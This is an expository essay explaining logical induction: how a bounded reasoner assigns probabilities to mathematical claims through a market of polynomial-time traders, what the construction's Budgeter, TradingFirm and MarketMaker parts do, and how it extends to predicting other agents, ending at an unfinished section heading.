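# Logical induction and reasoning among many bounded AI agents

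## What does it mean for bounded agents to reason about each other?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a computer program will output. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in 2016. They were mainly interested in a single AI system that has to reason about itself. But many situations where such a theory would be useful involve several agents trying to predict each other, such as programs bidding in an auction or negotiating a price. These agents are bounded, meaning that their computing time is too limited to work out every consequence of what they know.

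### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows which algorithm the computer runs but is unsure of its output. If the input comes from a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical. The observer has to look at the coin to settle it, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising the probabilities. If the computer is instead computing whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, the answer follows from the definition of π, and the observer lacks only the time to work it out. This is logical uncertainty, which concerns what a known computation or set of axioms implies and which thinking alone can reduce. Most practical problems involve both kinds.

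People cope with logical uncertainty fairly well. If asked for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, most would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that they do so even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly spread in the long run. Mathematicians make finer estimates of the same sort. Before trying any divisions, they can reasonably give a very large number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number with about 100 digits.

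Standard probability theory has no room for any of these estimates. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. A true claim about a digit of π is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement whatever, and in particular 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ. Therefore

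Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ).

A perfect Bayesian, a reasoner whose probabilities obey all the laws, is certain that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is true, it must then be certain of φ too, without having computed a single digit. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces Pr(φ) to be 0, so the reasoner can never give the sensible answer of one in ten. Yuan reaches the same conclusion by noting that the laws require equivalent statements to have equal probability. Every provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must have probability 1. This unrealistic assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950.

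An obvious fix is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested something similar in 1967, as others have since. This removes the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't determine what probability φ should have in the meantime.

The Dutch book argument also made theorists slow to loosen the laws of probability. According to this argument, a reasoner whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A bounded reasoner cannot meet this standard, because a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to make a certain profit. For example, a bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 3 can sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and is certain to keep the ten cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem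 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shortened version of the 2016 paper, concludes that only a logically omniscient reasoner could avoid every such loss.

When Aaronson (2016) presented the work to his blog readers in *Stuff That's Happened*, the physicist Matt Leifer replied in the comments that logical omniscience is a pseudo-problem. On his reading, the Dutch book argument only forbids bets that the agent itself *believes* to be sure losses, so a mathematician may bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational. He accepts that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims then need to add up only if the agent believes they are exclusive. Leifer's reading allows an agent to be unsure about a digit, but it gives little help in choosing between a probability of one in ten and nine in ten, since an agent with no firm belief about the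 digit breaks no rule with either number. Making that choice is most of what an agent has to do when it predicts another agent.

### Another agent as a program

MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one that can reason as if it knew a programming language and a program, without knowing what the program outputs. Suppose the program is an agent, B, and another agent, A, has B's source code and a record of everything B will see. What B will do is then a logical question with one answer, which follows from what A already knows. A lacks only the computing time to work it out. Outside this set-up, A rarely has the code or sees all of B's inputs, so part of its uncertainty is empirical, but the logical part remains however much A observes.

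Treating others as omniscient also leads to bad inferences about what they want. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced logical induction, gives the example of an AI system that tries to learn a person's preferences from their chess moves. If the person makes an unforced losing move, a system that assumes people know every consequence of the rules would have to conclude that the person wanted to lose. The better explanation is that the person could not see far enough ahead, but a model that doesn't allow for limited reasoning cannot represent this.

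If B isn't reasoning about A, the only difficulty in predicting B is the computation required. A can run B's code if it has time, and otherwise estimate what B will do. When B is also predicting A, computation is no longer the only difficulty.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show the difficulty with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar; if they differ, the second player does. Let both players be deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and let each have the other's source code (a standard trick in computability theory makes it possible to write such a pair). The natural way to play is to run the opponent and respond:

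```
A:  run B, then play the same side as B
B:  run A, then play the opposite side to A
```

A starts by running B, which starts by running A, and so on without end, so neither program ever makes a move.

The two programs cannot both predict each other correctly in this game, even by a cleverer method than simulation. Suppose A wins if their moves match and B wins if they differ. If A plays heads, B predicts this and plays tails. A predicts that and plays tails too, so B switches to heads, and then A switches to heads, which is where they started. Each program is deterministic, so it must play one side or the other, but no pair of moves is consistent with both predicting correctly. Extra power does not help either. A machine with a device that decides whether ordinary programs halt can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict another machine with the same device. The game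 theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly or take part in the game, but not both.

A time limit stops A and B from simulating each other forever, but it does not let both predict each other by simulation. If each must move within a thousand steps, A cannot in general simulate all thousand of B's steps and still have steps left to act on the result, and B is in the same position. At least one of them has to guess, and a theory of bounded reasoning ought to address the quality of that guess.

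### How game theory avoids the regress

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, resolves matching pennies by letting the players randomise. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of independently chosen strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. Each player then wins half the time whatever they do, so neither has a reason to change. Any other mixture can be exploited. For example, if the second player chooses heads 60% of the time, the first can win 60% of the rounds by always choosing heads. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, presents randomising as the way game theory avoids what would otherwise be a paradox.

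Players can sometimes do better when their moves are not independent. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over moves in which each player, knowing only its own move, has no reason to change it. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver gets 1 for going while the other waits, 0 for waiting, and −10 if both go and crash. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green, gives each an average of 0.5. The driver who sees green does best to go, knowing the other has red, and the driver who sees red does best to wait, knowing the other is about to go. Without a light, the symmetric Nash equilibrium has each driver going with probability 1/11. Both then average 0, and they crash one time in 121.

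In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and can base their moves on earlier rounds. This lets them learn and exploit each other's patterns. In matching pennies, a player who alternates between heads and tails plays each side half the time, as the equilibrium seems to require, but loses every round once the opponent notices the alternation.

A fact is common knowledge among players when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager privately messages each of two colleagues that a meeting has moved to noon, both know the new time, but neither can be sure that the other does. If the manager announces it with both of them in the room, the new time is common knowledge. Textbooks often assume that the rules of the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, which would require a bounded agent to know an endless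 list of facts.

In all these definitions, the players have already finished thinking. The definition of a Nash equilibrium gives a condition for a set of strategies to meet, but no procedure by which a player with a finite computer could find its own strategy or learn that the others have found theirs. Classical theory instead assumes perfect Bayesians, who can deduce the outcome of every action in every possible world. Fallenstein and colleagues grant that this is a workable first approximation, and a great deal of economics and statistics rests on it. But they object that it treats players as special objects. A game's description lists the players and their options in advance, while in the real world a player is a physical process like any other, and an agent that wants to predict it has to pick it out from its surroundings and model it with the same tools it uses for rocks and clouds.

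Attempts to derive equilibrium from reasoning, instead of assuming it, run into the regress again. *Embedded Agency* describes one form of this difficulty, the grain-of-truth problem. Agents need starting beliefs that give some probability to what the other agents actually do. In the framework of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents treat themselves and other agents as parts of one universe to be predicted. The proof that their predictions converge to the truth still depends on this condition about starting beliefs.

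### A theory for one reasoner

MIRI instead came to logical uncertainty through the problem of designing one highly reliable agent, a system that would pursue its objectives as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined. This problem was the largest part of the research programme that Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). It included how to reason with limited powers of deduction and how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. They defended starting with theory by pointing to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves. The description was useless as a program because the full tree is far too large, but without it nobody could have explained why a practical chess heuristic should work.

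Logical induction grew out of efforts by MIRI's researchers to design a reasoner that would notice both provable relations between claims, such as that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and statistical regularities, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. They had simple algorithms for each task, but were surprised that the algorithms seemed incompatible. Garrabrant's attempt to achieve both at once led to logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market that no efficient trader can exploit. According to MIRI, a reasoner that uses logical induction also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and learns to trust its future reasoning more than its present opinions.

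This kind of self-knowledge has its own version of matching pennies. In the 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks for the probability of the claim "you will assign less than 80% to this claim at 10am tomorrow". The claim becomes false if you grow too confident in it, and true otherwise. A logical inductor, their name for a reasoner that meets the market criterion, assigns probabilities that converge to 80% on a sequence of such claims. As in the game, a definite answer would defeat itself but a probability does not. Here, though, the reasoner is predicting only itself, so no other agent's code is involved.

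Only one sentence, in the discussion at the end of the 2016 paper, extends the theory to other agents. In it, Garrabrant and colleagues write that they expect logical inductors to serve already as a "drop-in replacement" for the omniscient or perfectly Bayesian reasoners of game theory and economics, but the paper has no theorem about games to support this. They also call their algorithm impractical and note that it does not make decisions, whereas a player in a game has to choose a move as well as predict one. Predicting another agent also differs from predicting the digits of π, which are the same whatever anyone believes, because agent B's next move may depend on what agent A predicts and on what B predicts about A. The question is whether a theory made for one bounded reasoner, thinking about mathematics and about itself, still helps when many bounded agents have to predict and reason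 about one another.

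## How does a market of traders produce beliefs about mathematics?

Logical induction uses a market in which every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 offers to buy or sell shares in it at 60 cents, so bad probabilities cost the reasoner money.

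### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Each day the reasoner writes down a belief state, a finite list of sentences with a price between 0 and 1 beside each. Any sentence not on the list has a price of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence of these lists a market and picture it as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column each day. Writing the prices out separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with a long enough string of ones they have to count. The answer isn't among the reasoner's beliefs until it has counted and filled in the cell.

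New facts come from a deductive process, which slowly reveals proven sentences. Formally, it is a growing sequence of finite sets D<sub>1</sub> ⊆ D<sub>2</sub> ⊆ D<sub>3</sub> ⊆ …, where D<sub>n</sub> contains everything proven by day n. For example, D<sub>n</sub> could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A public database of machine-checked proofs could also serve as the deductive process.

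The theory uses worlds to value shares before any proof arrives, as most shares must be. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D<sub>n</sub> true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Two unrelated sentences φ and ψ allow four combinations of true and false. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", three combinations remain, because φ and ψ can't both be false.

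This test is deliberately weak. A plausible world can make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 3 and a 7 until the deductive process has revealed enough arithmetic to rule this out. A stronger test that admitted only worlds consistent with all the axioms would bring back the requirement of logical omniscience, because no program can carry out such a test in general. The weak test needs only a finite table of truth values for the sentences in question.

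### What counts as beating the market

A trading strategy for day n is a rule that turns prices into an order. It has the form

T<sub>n</sub> = ξ<sub>1</sub>·(φ<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) + … + ξ<sub>k</sub>·(φ<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>),

where p<sub>1</sub> is today's price of the sentence φ<sub>1</sub> and ξ<sub>1</sub> is the number of shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. Each bracket is what one share pays minus what it costs. The quantities ξ are not fixed numbers but functions of the prices up to and including today's. They must be continuous, so that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

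One such strategy compares φ with "not not φ", which is true in exactly the same cases. If φ is cheaper by 5 cents, the strategy buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of "not not φ". The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of a quarter of a cent.

A trader is a sequence of these strategies, one for each day. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

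To decide whether a trader beats the market, take every day n and every world W that is plausible on that day. Work out the trader's net worth in that world by counting its cash, adding $1 for each share it holds in a true sentence and subtracting $1 for each such share it has sold. The results form the set

{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above, meaning that the trader could lose only a limited amount but could gain an unlimited amount.

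For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence is proved on day 10. The trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 and the sentence is still false in some plausible world. From day 10 onwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents for every day it has traded. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

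Trading can count as exploitation even if no share ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that can keep buying at those prices exploits the market.

A trader's possible gains also count, even if no proof will ever confirm them. Suppose the axioms can neither prove nor refute φ, and its price falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since φ is always true in some plausible world, the trader's possible gains grow without limit too. To prevent this, a market has to keep the price of such a sentence away from 0 and, by a similar argument,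 away from 1.

The limit on losses excludes traders that profit by taking ever larger risks. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares and resells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It could lose more in each round than in the last, so it does not count as exploiting the market, however much it makes.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The prices of such a market form a logical inductor. This criterion is looser than the Dutch book standard, because a logical inductor may accept bets that are sure to lose, as long as no efficient strategy can keep profiting from them without limit.

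The criterion therefore constrains prices only in the long run, not on any particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can win only a finite amount in a million days. But if the price of φ kept swinging below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents a swing without ever holding more than one share. The criterion rules out such a trader, so the price must settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to show that the prices obey all the laws of probability in the limit.

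### The three parts of the algorithm

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that a program that meets the criterion exists for every deductive process. The proof builds this program from three procedures. Budgeter limits each trader's losses, TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

**Budgeter** takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. Before each order, it works out how much the trader could lose in every plausible world, and it scales the whole order down if the loss would exceed what remains of the budget. Let V(W) be the trader's net worth in world W before today and L(W) the amount that today's order would lose there. Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

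1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + V(W))).

Suppose the budget is $1, and in some plausible world the trader is already down 70 cents and would lose another 60 today. Only 30 cents remain, so Budgeter halves the order. If the trader's own orders have already lost the whole budget in a world that was plausible on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from then on.

If the budget is large enough, Budgeter does not change the orders of a trader that would exploit the market. Such a trader's possible losses are bounded by definition, so some whole number of dollars covers them.

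**TradingFirm** needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can reliably tell which other programs run in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program has not produced a valid strategy when its limit for the day runs out, its order for that day is blank. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The kth trader joins on day k, and because nobody knows in advance which budget will suit it, TradingFirm includes a copy of it with every whole-dollar budget. Writing B<sub>n</sub><sup>k,b</sup> for the day-n order of trader k with budget b, the firm's order is

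F<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> 2<sup>−k−b</sup> · B<sub>n</sub><sup>k,b</sup>.

The first trader gets a weight of 1/4 with a $1 budget, 1/8 with a $2 budget and so on, which adds up to 1/2. The second trader's weights add up to 1/4. The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but a program can compute it because budgets above a certain size all lead to the same orders so far.

The weights limit how much bad traders' losses can offset a good trader's gains. Trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b · 2<sup>−k−b</sup> dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. So if one of the budgeted traders is G dollars ahead in some plausible world, the firm is ahead by at least 2<sup>−k−b</sup>·G − 2 dollars in that world. Without budgets, a bad trader could lose money as fast as a good one made it, and the firm's total would not reveal the gains or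 the losses.

**MarketMaker** receives the firm's strategy as a function of today's prices and looks for prices that leave it nothing to gain. This is easy with one sentence. If the firm would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, then its order, which changes continuously, must be zero somewhere in between. With several sentences, the order for one can depend on the price of another, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices together. The proof considers a rule for adjusting them:

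new price = old price + shares the firm would buy at the old prices,

cut off at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. At such a point, every sentence that the firm buys costs $1, every sentence that it sells costs nothing, and it leaves the rest alone. Buying at $1 and selling at 0 can never make a profit, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

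The fixed point may involve numbers that a computer cannot write exactly. MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists close to the fixed point. The brute-force search makes the algorithm far too slow for practical use.

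A single recursion joins the three parts:

```
prices(n) = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(prices(1), ..., prices(n−1)),
                        prices(1), ..., prices(n−1))
```

Each day, TradingFirm builds the combined strategy from the price history, MarketMaker finds that day's prices, and those prices become part of the history used the next day.

Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit these prices. Over all days, the firm's gains add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If a trader exploited the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would too, and G would grow without bound. The firm receives a fixed fraction of G and loses at most $2 on everything else, so its own gains would also grow without bound, which contradicts the $1 limit.

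The same inequality limits how much each trader can win. Since 2<sup>−k−b</sup>·G − 2 is less than 1, G must be less than 3 · 2<sup>k+b</sup>. The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $5, can therefore never be more than $98,304 ahead. This limit is large relative to the budget, but the criterion requires only that it be finite.

The construction contains a regress like the one in matching pennies, because today's orders and today's prices depend on each other. MarketMaker takes the whole rule that connects prices to orders and solves for prices that are consistent with the resulting orders, which avoids simulating the back-and-forth. It can do this because the traders must submit their rules before it sets the prices.

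### A market with two traders

The proofs from the deductive process enter this algorithm only through Budgeter. MarketMaker doesn't use them, because it sets prices at which the firm can't profit in any world, plausible or not. A small example shows how proofs still change the prices.

Suppose a new sentence comes up each day, all of the same kind, such as "this program outputs 1 on input n". A proof of each arrives the next morning. Trader A has weight 1/2 and orders 0.8 − p shares at price p, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader B has weight 1/4 and orders 0.3 − p shares. Their combined order is

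½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 0.475/0.75, or about 0.63. This is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, with A counting twice as much as B.

At that price, A offers to buy a sixth of a share and B offers to sell a third. After weighting, each order is for a twelfth of a share, so they cancel. A pays B about 5.3 cents. When the proof arrives, the twelfth of a share is worth 8.3 cents, so A gains about 3.1 cents and B loses the same amount. If the sentence had turned out false, A would have lost the 5.3 cents to B.

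Each trader now has a single budget of $1. After weighting, A can lose at most 50 cents and B at most 25. If all the sentences are true, the money moves as follows.

| Day | Price | A's funds after the proof | B's funds after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50.0 cents | 25.0 cents |
| 1 | 0.63 | 53.1 cents | 21.9 cents |
| 8 | 0.63 | 74.4 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 9 | 0.75 | 75.0 cents | 0 |
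| 10 | 0.80 | 75.0 cents | 0 |

The price stays the same for eight days. On the ninth, B has too little left to cover its usual sale, so Budgeter scales the sale down and the clearing price rises to 75 cents. B then loses the rest of its money. From the tenth day on, A is the only trader with money, and the price is 80 cents, the price at which A doesn't trade.

All the sentences are true, so that price is still too low, but A cannot profit from the difference. Suppose a third trader, C, joins on day 10 with a weight of 1/8 and orders 1 − p shares. The price rises to 84 cents, and now A is the one selling too cheaply. It loses about a third of a cent a day to C. After about 230 days A has nothing left and the price reaches $1. From then on, the market assigns each new sentence a probability of 1 a day before its proof arrives.

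In the full algorithm, each trader also has copies with larger budgets, so a trader's influence fades in stages. A proof still affects the price of the next sentence only by changing how much each trader can afford to bet on it.

### Why the orders have to be continuous

The argument for clearing prices fails if a trader may change its order abruptly. The standard example is a market version of the brain-scanner claim, the sentence χ, "my price today is below 0.5". Logicians can construct such self-referential sentences in arithmetic by the technique Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem. A share in χ pays $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

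No price clears the market if a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price, because its order is never zero. A fixed point could also occur at a price of $0 if the trader sold there, or at $1 if it bought there, but this trader does the opposite. The trader would be right every time, so the reasoner would lose about 50 cents or more on each share, whatever price it chose.

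A continuous trader can only approximate this one. For example, it might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one share at 51 cents, and adjust its order steadily at prices in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so that price clears the market.

When the price of χ is exactly 50 cents, χ is false, so selling it would be profitable. But a trader that always sold a tenth of a share would push the clearing price down to 49.9 cents. At that price χ is true, and the seller loses. The price stays so close to 50 cents that no continuous trader can reliably profit by betting on which side the price falls. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this restriction on traders as limited precision, meaning that a trader's orders can depend on the prices but not on arbitrarily small differences between them.

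The mathematics resembles that of randomising in matching pennies, because John Nash used Brouwer's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. The market looks even more like a game if a trader, instead of smoothing out the jump at 50 cents, declares that at exactly this price it will accept any order between buying one share and selling one. Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem covers such rules, and Garrabrant and colleagues list them among the possible variations.

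### Are the traders agents?

The traders inside a logical inductor are much simpler than agents that reason about one another. Each trader is a rule that turns a history of prices into an order, and most of the rules on TradingFirm's list are useless.

A trader doesn't need a view of the world to make money. If φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1 without knowing what φ means. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives a weight to every computable hypothesis and shifts the weights towards those that predict well. The main difference is that each of its hypotheses has to predict everything the reasoner observes, while a trader in a logical inductor can correct one kind of mistake in the shared prices and ignore the rest.

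This division of labour lets the algorithm start with almost no information. The theorems it receives could be as bare as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true" and "sentence 8517 is false", with no explanation of what the numbers stand for. From a stream of such facts, the algorithm learns to predict whichever theory the theorem-proving program works in, such as arithmetic or set theory.

Traders have no goals beyond profit, and most do not aim even at that. The algorithm tracks each trader's gains and losses and uses them to limit how much it can trade, but it does not require the trader to seek a profit, and the list of traders includes rules that always lose. A bidder in an auction, by contrast, wants the object on sale, and its bids affect who gets it. A trader can act only through the market. Its trades can affect whether a sentence such as χ, which is about the prices, is true,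 but they cannot change a digit of π.

The traders also don't have to predict each other. They have access only to the shared prices, while MarketMaker receives every active trader's complete strategy and finds prices for all of them together. Two companies' bidding programs have no such procedure between them, and neither company would reveal its strategy in advance. The inner market is thus a way for one reasoner to combine many pieces of advice, not yet a model of a society of agents. Modeling several agents with this theory would require giving each one its own logical inductor, with a separate market inside.

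### Can every logical inductor be described as a market?

The algorithm is one way to meet the criterion, and other programs might meet it quite differently. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth proves that every logical inductor can still be described as a market, because some market containing every polynomial-time trader produces exactly the same prices. He compares this with decision theory, where it is useful to know that maximising expected utility has certain good properties, but it would be better to know that every procedure with those properties amounts to maximising expected utility.

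The proof adds one more trader to the market. Start with a single trader T and a given sequence of prices P that T cannot exploit. Let T(P) be T's order at those prices, and define a balancing trader M by

M(P) = −T(P).

M sells whatever T buys, so the market clears at the prices P. If M had unlimited money, this would work for any prices, including unreasonable ones. With a finite budget, M would eventually run out of money if T could exploit the prices, because M loses whatever T gains, and the market would stop clearing. If T cannot exploit the prices, its gains have a limit, and a finite budget can cover M's losses. With many traders, M takes the opposite side of their combined order. This works even for an infinite list of traders, provided that their budgets add up to a finite amount, as they do with the weights in TradingFirm.

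For example, suppose the prices to be reproduced in the two-trader market are 50 cents every day instead of 63. At 50 cents, A and B together order 0.475 − 0.375 = 0.1 shares, which M has to sell. If every sentence turns out true, M loses 5 cents on the first day and at least as much on every later day, so it eventually exhausts any finite budget. This is the right result, because traders can exploit a market that prices a long run of true sentences at 50 cents.

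M is defined only once the prices are known, so the theorem shows how to describe an existing inductor but does not help compute one. It also does not show that the inductor contains a market, because, as Wentworth points out, a program could reach the same prices without simulating any traders. M may also be slower than any polynomial-time trader, since it has to reproduce whatever the inductor does.

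A reader of the post commented that the original algorithm has no trader on the other side, because the combined firm deals only with MarketMaker. The reader suggested a simpler way to supply one. The opposite of a polynomial-time trader also runs in polynomial time, so every trader already has a partner on the list that could take the other side of its bets. But if the two traders in each pair have equal weight, their orders cancel at every price. The market is then compatible with the inductor's prices but doesn't determine them.

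Wentworth concludes more broadly that models of agents should often replace a single utility function with a market of subagents. This is a claim about how to represent one agent, and it doesn't imply that a group of agents who trade with each other will form a logical inductor. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit the prices, while a real market has a finite number of participants and can leave a pattern unexploited because none of them has noticed it.

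### Earlier methods and other logics

Parts of the construction are older than logical induction. About a decade earlier, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster announces a probability and a sceptic bets against it. If the sceptic's bet depends continuously on the announced probability, the forecaster can always choose a probability at which the bet gains nothing. MarketMaker does the same for many sentences together. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used a prediction market to build a learning algorithm that bets on events. Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 paper extends the idea to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market's own prices.

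The same method would give a cruder inductor if the traders were limited to linear time. The basic sentences could also cover more than mathematics. Some could describe the pixels of a webcam image and others the outputs of programs, with the deductive process supplying both observations and theorems. The market would then handle empirical and logical uncertainty together.

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" are harder to change because they are part of the definition of a plausible world. Logical induction therefore cannot serve as an independent argument for classical logic or the usual laws of probability. If the prices of φ and "not φ" end up adding to $1, this is partly because the set-up already assumes that exactly one of them is true.

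Sam Eisenstat has developed a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In this version, the prices of φ and "not φ" no longer have to add to $1. Adding "φ or not φ" as an assumption restores the classical probabilities.

One can also build the market without choosing a logic in advance. The goods can be anything with a price between $0 and $1, and the logic is determined by which exchanges are safe at any prices. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains tomorrow is always worth at least as much as one that pays only if it rains tomorrow and the morning is cloudy, so a trader can safely trade the second for the first. In general, one good logically implies another if trading it for the other is safe at any prices.

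In such a market, selling a share one doesn't own works like buying a share in the statement's negation. The seller has to set aside $1 for each share in case the price rises to its maximum, so the position is worth $1 minus the share's price.

The market could even work without a separate deductive process, because a trader with unlimited money could hold a sentence's price at $1 by buying whatever anyone sells. This would affect the other traders in the same way as the arrival of a proof.

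## What can a logical inductor learn about another agent?

Suppose agent A forms its beliefs with a logical inductor, and agent B is a program that outputs heads or tails once a day. Let h<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "B plays heads on day n", with B's source code written out in full, and let a<sub>n</sub> be A's price for h<sub>n</sub> on day n. How much A can learn about B depends on how a<sub>n</sub> behaves over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of theorems about such prices. The theorems cover computations in general, so each one applies to B if B meets its conditions.

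All the theorems below assume that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent and strong enough to prove what any terminating program outputs, as those of Peano arithmetic are. The theorems apply to infinite sequences of sentences that some program can write down in polynomial time. The sentences h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, … meet this condition however slow B is, because writing down a question about a program doesn't require running it.

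### When a fast program can produce B's moves

The theorem for predictable agents is provability induction, which covers any computation. If a program can list a sequence of theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … in polynomial time, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the listed sentences are disprovable instead, the price approaches 0. If the price of a theorem φ<sub>n</sub> on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share when that happened, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and start again. It would make at least 10 cents a round with never more than one share at risk, so it would exploit the market.

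The sentences h<sub>n</sub> are usually a mixture of truths and falsehoods, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But if B's running time is polynomial in n, a program can run B for day n and write down whichever of "B plays heads on day n" and "B plays tails on day n" is true. This produces a list of theorems in polynomial time, so A's prices for them approach 1. By a companion theorem, the sum of A's prices for "heads" and "tails" also approaches 1, because exactly one of them is true each day. Therefore a<sub>n</sub> approaches 1 on the days when B plays heads and 0 on the days when it plays tails.

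Suppose B plays heads whenever the nth digit of π is even. Known algorithms compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so A's price must eventually be close to the right answer for every digit, whereas a person would go on saying "one half" indefinitely. B's moves for days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also form a polynomial-time list, so on day n A's price for B's move on day n² approaches the truth too.

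B doesn't have to be fast, as long as some fast program outputs B's moves. For example, if B deliberates for an exponentially long time but always plays heads, the sentences h<sub>n</sub> are all theorems, and a fast program can list them without running B.

If no fast program predicts B's moves, A can still learn how those moves are related. Suppose B plays rock, paper or scissors and takes far too long to run. A's prices for the three possible moves on each day still approach a sum of 1. If B always plays rock when one of its subroutines reports an error, A also learns to price "B plays rock" at least as high as "the subroutine reports an error".

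B could also output claims instead of moves. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate provability induction with the mathematicians Ramanujan, who produced results without proofs, and Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of the claims, Hardy comes to believe new ones whose proofs are far beyond him. The theorem requires every claim to be provable. If one claim in ten were false and no fast program could find the false ones, the probability A assigns to each new claim would approach 0.9.

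### Whether B moves at all

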